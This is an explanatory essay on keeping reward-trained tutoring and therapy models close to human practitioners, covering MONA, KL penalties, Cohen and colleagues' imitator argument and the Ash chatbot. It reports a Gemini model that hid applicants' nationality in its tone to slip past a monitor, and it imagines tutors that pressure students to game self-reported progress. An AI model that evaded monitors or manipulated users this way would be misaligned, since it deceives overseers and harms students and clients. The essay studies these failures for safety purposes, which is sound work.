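Training a model to imitate only successful examples turns into optimization after enough rounds, so a developer who wants some of the benefit of rewards needs a limit that holds however long training runs. The limit can restrict what the reward depends on, how far the model's behavior may move from that of the practitioners it copied, or which of the model's choices the reward can affect.

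### Rewarding a message for where it seems to lead

The method that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", restricts what the reward may depend on. In each situation s, the model learns to choose the act a that maximizes

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where r_now is any reward that the act earns immediately and r_approval is foresight approval, the overseer's present estimate of how much the act improves later prospects. Nothing that happens afterwards, such as the result of the June exam, changes either number.

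In one experiment, a Gemini model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances with more doubt than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and the monitor almost never flagged this. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit a slanted rewrite for the later decision, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

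A therapy model could similarly use the tone of its remarks in week two to make a client more likely to report progress in week eight. MONA removes the reward for such a plan even if no supervisor would have noticed it, but it doesn't help against manipulation within a single message.

The protection also requires that approval not depend on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewrite by giving it to a frozen decision-making model and checking the resulting decision. The hidden signals came back, although the training still looked only one step ahead. A supervisor who waits for the client's questionnaire before scoring a message would create the same problem. Hiring better forecasters can also create it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bid accordingly, which would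 lead the overseer to reward the trick unknowingly.

This advice applies less when waiting would give the rater facts she lacks. In the shopping experiment, an assistant became more honest when customers rated it after learning what they had bought. Before that, they had only the assistant's word for what each television could do. A teacher who reads a tutor's drafts already knows the algebra, so she gains less by waiting. Someone supervising a therapy model is closer to the customers' position, because nobody can look up whether a client will recover.

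The drawback of MONA is that the model improves only as far as the overseer can foresee. Suppose the approval accurately estimates how well things would go if the model sent this message and the practitioner handled everything afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained model then earns at least as much reward as the practitioner. They describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation as a zero-step improvement. In the running example, a tutor trained this way would always give a hint.

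An AI tutor trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn an explanation whose value no teacher can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Therapists' foresight may be especially limited, because they rarely find out which of their choices helped. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

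### Rating a therapist's skill

Two projects have trained therapy models on scores for the therapist's conduct instead of the patient's recovery. Neither is an example of MONA, because the scores measure how well a therapist carries out the method and don't predict the effects of each message.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on ten-message conversations with simulated patients. An AI judge scored each finished conversation on nine skills from a standard scale for cognitive behavioural therapy, such as setting an agenda and asking for feedback. The reward was the skill score minus a penalty for each of four types of safety failure, such as ignoring a crisis. Therapists who didn't know which model they were rating scored its skill at 0.15 before training and 0.57 after, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rate of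 safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. By the AI judge's count, the failure rate was 43% after training without the penalty and 13% after training with it.

In the same test, imitating human therapists by fine-tuning on their transcripts lowered the skill score from 0.23 to 0.15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.59. Better instructions alone raised it to 0.49. But the test may be unfair to imitation. A therapist halfway through a real session has no reason to set an agenda, and ten messages leave little time to show every skill on the scale. When the researchers applied the same judge to 110 good sessions by human clinicians, the average across all eleven skills was only 0.41. Those clinicians may not have been practising this kind of therapy, but the result suggests that a high score partly reflects how visibly a therapist follows the method.

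Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, found the same order for acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to painful thoughts instead of removing them. Supervised fine-tuning on 50 AI-written transcripts lowered a small Llama model's score for following the method from 26.3 to 22.1. Preference training, which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one, raised it to 29.5. Tahir suspects that with so few examples, the model trained by imitation learned the transcripts' surface features but not the approach behind them.

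Both results are evidence that fine-tuning a small model on a limited set of transcripts can make it worse. They are weak evidence about helping real people, because the patients in both comparisons were simulated and an AI judge compared the training methods. A therapy model can also follow a therapeutic method closely with a client who isn't getting better.

### Keeping the model near the practitioners

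Developers can instead reward the outcome itself but charge the model for moving away from the practitioners. Let π₀ be the practitioners' policy. Training then maximizes

(average reward under π) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the sum over all acts of π(a)·log[π(a)/π₀(a)]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two policies are identical and becomes very large if the model often does something that practitioners almost never do. The number β sets the price of moving away.

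At the best policy, moving a little probability from one act to another can't bring any gain. The quantity R(a) − β·log[π(a)/π₀(a)] must therefore be the same for every act, and solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(R(a)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a belief update in which the practitioners' habits are the starting belief about what to do, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

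The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Training | Hint | Answer | Pressure | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.61 |
| Self-reported progress, β = 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Self-reported progress, β = 0.05 | 15% | 1% | 85% | 0.44 |
| Exam score, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.07% | 0.69 |

With self-reported progress as the reward and β at 0.1, the tutor pressures students in a fifth of its messages. Their exam scores barely change, because pressure has mostly replaced handing over the answer, which helped just as little on the exam. A developer who watched only exam results would therefore miss the problem. Halving β then makes pressure the tutor's normal behaviour. Pressure overtakes hints at a β of about 0.07, but a developer couldn't know this threshold in advance, because it depends on how rare pressure was to begin with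 and how much reward it gets.

With the exam as the reward, the same β of 0.1 almost eliminates pressure. The exam-trained tutor ends up 0.27 nats from the practitioners (nats are the units of distance when using natural logarithms). If the developer raises β on self-reported progress until that tutor is also 0.27 nats away, it still pressures students in 13% of its messages, so closeness to the practitioners doesn't explain the difference. The choice of reward therefore matters as much as how closely the tutor is held to the practitioners. Farquhar and colleagues make the related objection that the distance such penalties use has no direct connection to how dangerous an act is or how hard it is to supervise.

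### When the leash is tied to a copy

The formula rules out anything practitioners never do. π₀ is zero for such an act, so no reward can make it more likely. But developers have only a model trained to imitate the practitioners' policy, and a limited number of lessons can't establish that a teacher would never say a particular thing.

Suppose the copy assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an insult that no practitioner has ever used, and that the insult scores a perfect 1.0 on self-reported progress. With a β of 0.05, the trained tutor uses it in about 6% of messages. The tutor's distance from the copy is still finite, but its distance from the practitioners is infinite because they never use the insult.

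Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap gets more dangerous as models become more capable. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, consider plain imitation probably safe from catastrophe, so their concern here is the reward that developers add to it. Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, it has no data on what the humans would do next. It must therefore give substantial weight to the rule "behave like the humans until this happens, then maximize the reward", because that rule is short and fits all the data so far.

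A policy that follows the rule can get close to the highest possible reward while staying near the imitator. The bound on its distance from the imitator depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the new event and one further number, but not on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

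The researchers also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. The teacher was rewarded according to how positive another program rated the student's replies. Training could move the teacher at most 10 or 20 nats from the original model over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student was rated neutral, which earned half the maximum reward, and once both had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the teacher's distance from the original model. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." Yet the 10-nat teacher also moved a good way towards silence. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat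 teacher 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show exactly the failure their theorem describes. Their experiment also used Mixtral, which predicts text in general rather than imitating good teachers, and a reward that gave half marks for silence, which a better reward would not have done. But the experiment shows how a model can incur a penalty once for entering a simple, unusual pattern and then little further penalty for staying in it. A tutor that ended every exchange by asking the student to agree that she had improved would also be following a simple pattern.

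Developers should limit the total distance over a conversation instead of the distance per message. In the running example, the tutor that pressures students in 20% of messages moves only 0.48 nats per message, but this adds up to 97 nats over a 200-message course.

Cohen and colleagues propose limiting how far the tutor can depart from a more cautious imitator. This imitator keeps every well-supported explanation of the practitioners' behaviour and gives each act the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns. If three explanations put the chance of an insult at 2%, 0.1% and zero, it uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the tutor asks a human teacher what to do. As long as the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, this limit is at least as strict as one based on the practitioners themselves.

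Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and keeping a human constantly on call would be expensive at first. The approach also wouldn't remove the pressure in the running example, since practitioners use pressure in 1% of messages and a reward for self-reported progress could still amplify it.

### Copying the words and optimizing a few choices

A simpler design trains the model what to say entirely by imitation and uses outcomes only to make a few decisions around the conversation, such as which exercise comes next. The algorithm in the Taipei trial worked this way when it chose among four levels of difficulty.

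Restricting the choices can make even a poor measure safe. Suppose the tutor in the running example can only give a hint or the answer, and training rewards self-reported progress. Hints score 0.6 and answers 0.5, so the tutor learns to always give hints, and its students average 0.70 on the exam. The measure that led to 100% pressure now gives the best result in the table of acts, because the developer has removed the one way to exploit it. The restriction wouldn't protect against an even worse measure, such as how pleased the student was that afternoon, which would train the tutor to always give the answer.

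Removing pressure completely is harder when the words come from a copied practitioner, because the copy may pressure students under any setting. But the developer can measure the worst case in advance. Suppose a tutor has a plain manner, in which 0.5% of the copied messages include pressure, and a warm manner, in which 3% do. A reward for self-reported progress may make the system choose the warm manner every time. Pressure would then rise to 3% but no further, because no mix of the two manners can exceed the higher rate. If the reward applied to the words themselves, pressure could rise above 3%.

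This guarantee assumes that the choices don't lead to conversations unlike those the developer tested. A student who gets only very hard problems may become upset, and practitioners may pressure upset students more. Developers should therefore run whole courses with each option fixed and read what the tutor says late in the course. They should also ask whether they would accept each option for every user on every occasion. Even the timing of reminders could do harm, because an algorithm rewarded for long conversations could learn to send reminders when a lonely person can't sleep.

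The benefits will probably be modest, since the Taipei trial showed a small gain and the Dutch trial of tutoring instructions showed no clear one. The design also can't discover better explanations, because it doesn't use the reward to train them.

### Ash, whose maker rewards the conversation itself

The therapy chatbot Ash takes the less restricted approach. Slingshot AI's July 2025 statement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, describes three stages of training. The company first trained a model on a large collection of behavioural-health data covering many styles of therapy. Its clinicians then refined the model, for example by teaching it when to challenge someone and when to end a conversation. Finally, reinforcement learning adapts Ash to each user, using "immediate and longer-term" signals from the conversation.

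The first two stages resemble the training of Therabot, which learned from expert-written dialogues. The third differs because the reward can change what Ash says to a vulnerable person. Slingshot AI contrasts Ash with assistants "designed to tell users what they want to hear", but doesn't specify the reward signals in its statement. If they include users' approval, return visits or symptom questionnaires, Ash could learn to improve those measures without helping anyone. A penalty for moving away from the clinicians' version would limit this, but the statement doesn't mention one.

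The main published evidence on Ash's effects is a pilot study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which followed 305 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety for up to ten weeks. By the last follow-up, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, but the researchers classed 48% of participants as non-responders. At six weeks, about 2% of those who answered the depression questionnaire had got worse.

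The pilot had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from Ash. People often look for help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, as patients on waiting lists do. The pilot also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, which leaves out anyone who tried Ash and quit immediately. Within the two groups that were getting better, users who spent more time with Ash improved more, but feeling better may have led them to keep using it. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot, and a third is on its advisory board.

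Hull and colleagues didn't analyse what Ash said in its conversations, which is the most important gap for the question of manipulation. They did check how it handled crises. Clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed users to suitable help in all 76 sessions that its safety system flagged, and a sample of 1,200 sessions contained no crisis that the system had missed. These checks wouldn't catch a chatbot that gently talked people into reporting progress on the questionnaires, which were part of the same app. The pilot also tested only the finished product, so it can't separate the effect of the reinforcement stage from the effect of the earlier copying.

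Aguilar (2025) reports in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, that the study was poorly received. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* defends it as a test of feasibility but agrees that it can't support causal claims. The writer of that piece discloses that he is a consultant to Slingshot.

Aguilar (2026) reported in January that Slingshot had told users in the United Kingdom that Ash would no longer be available there, because of concerns that it might break regulations. Slingshot had launched Ash as an AI for therapy, but the company's slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website call it a "consumer wellbeing app". Aguilar writes that British rules leave little room for a product to avoid regulation as a medical device by claiming to be for wellness. The report gives no indication that Ash had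 harmed anyone.
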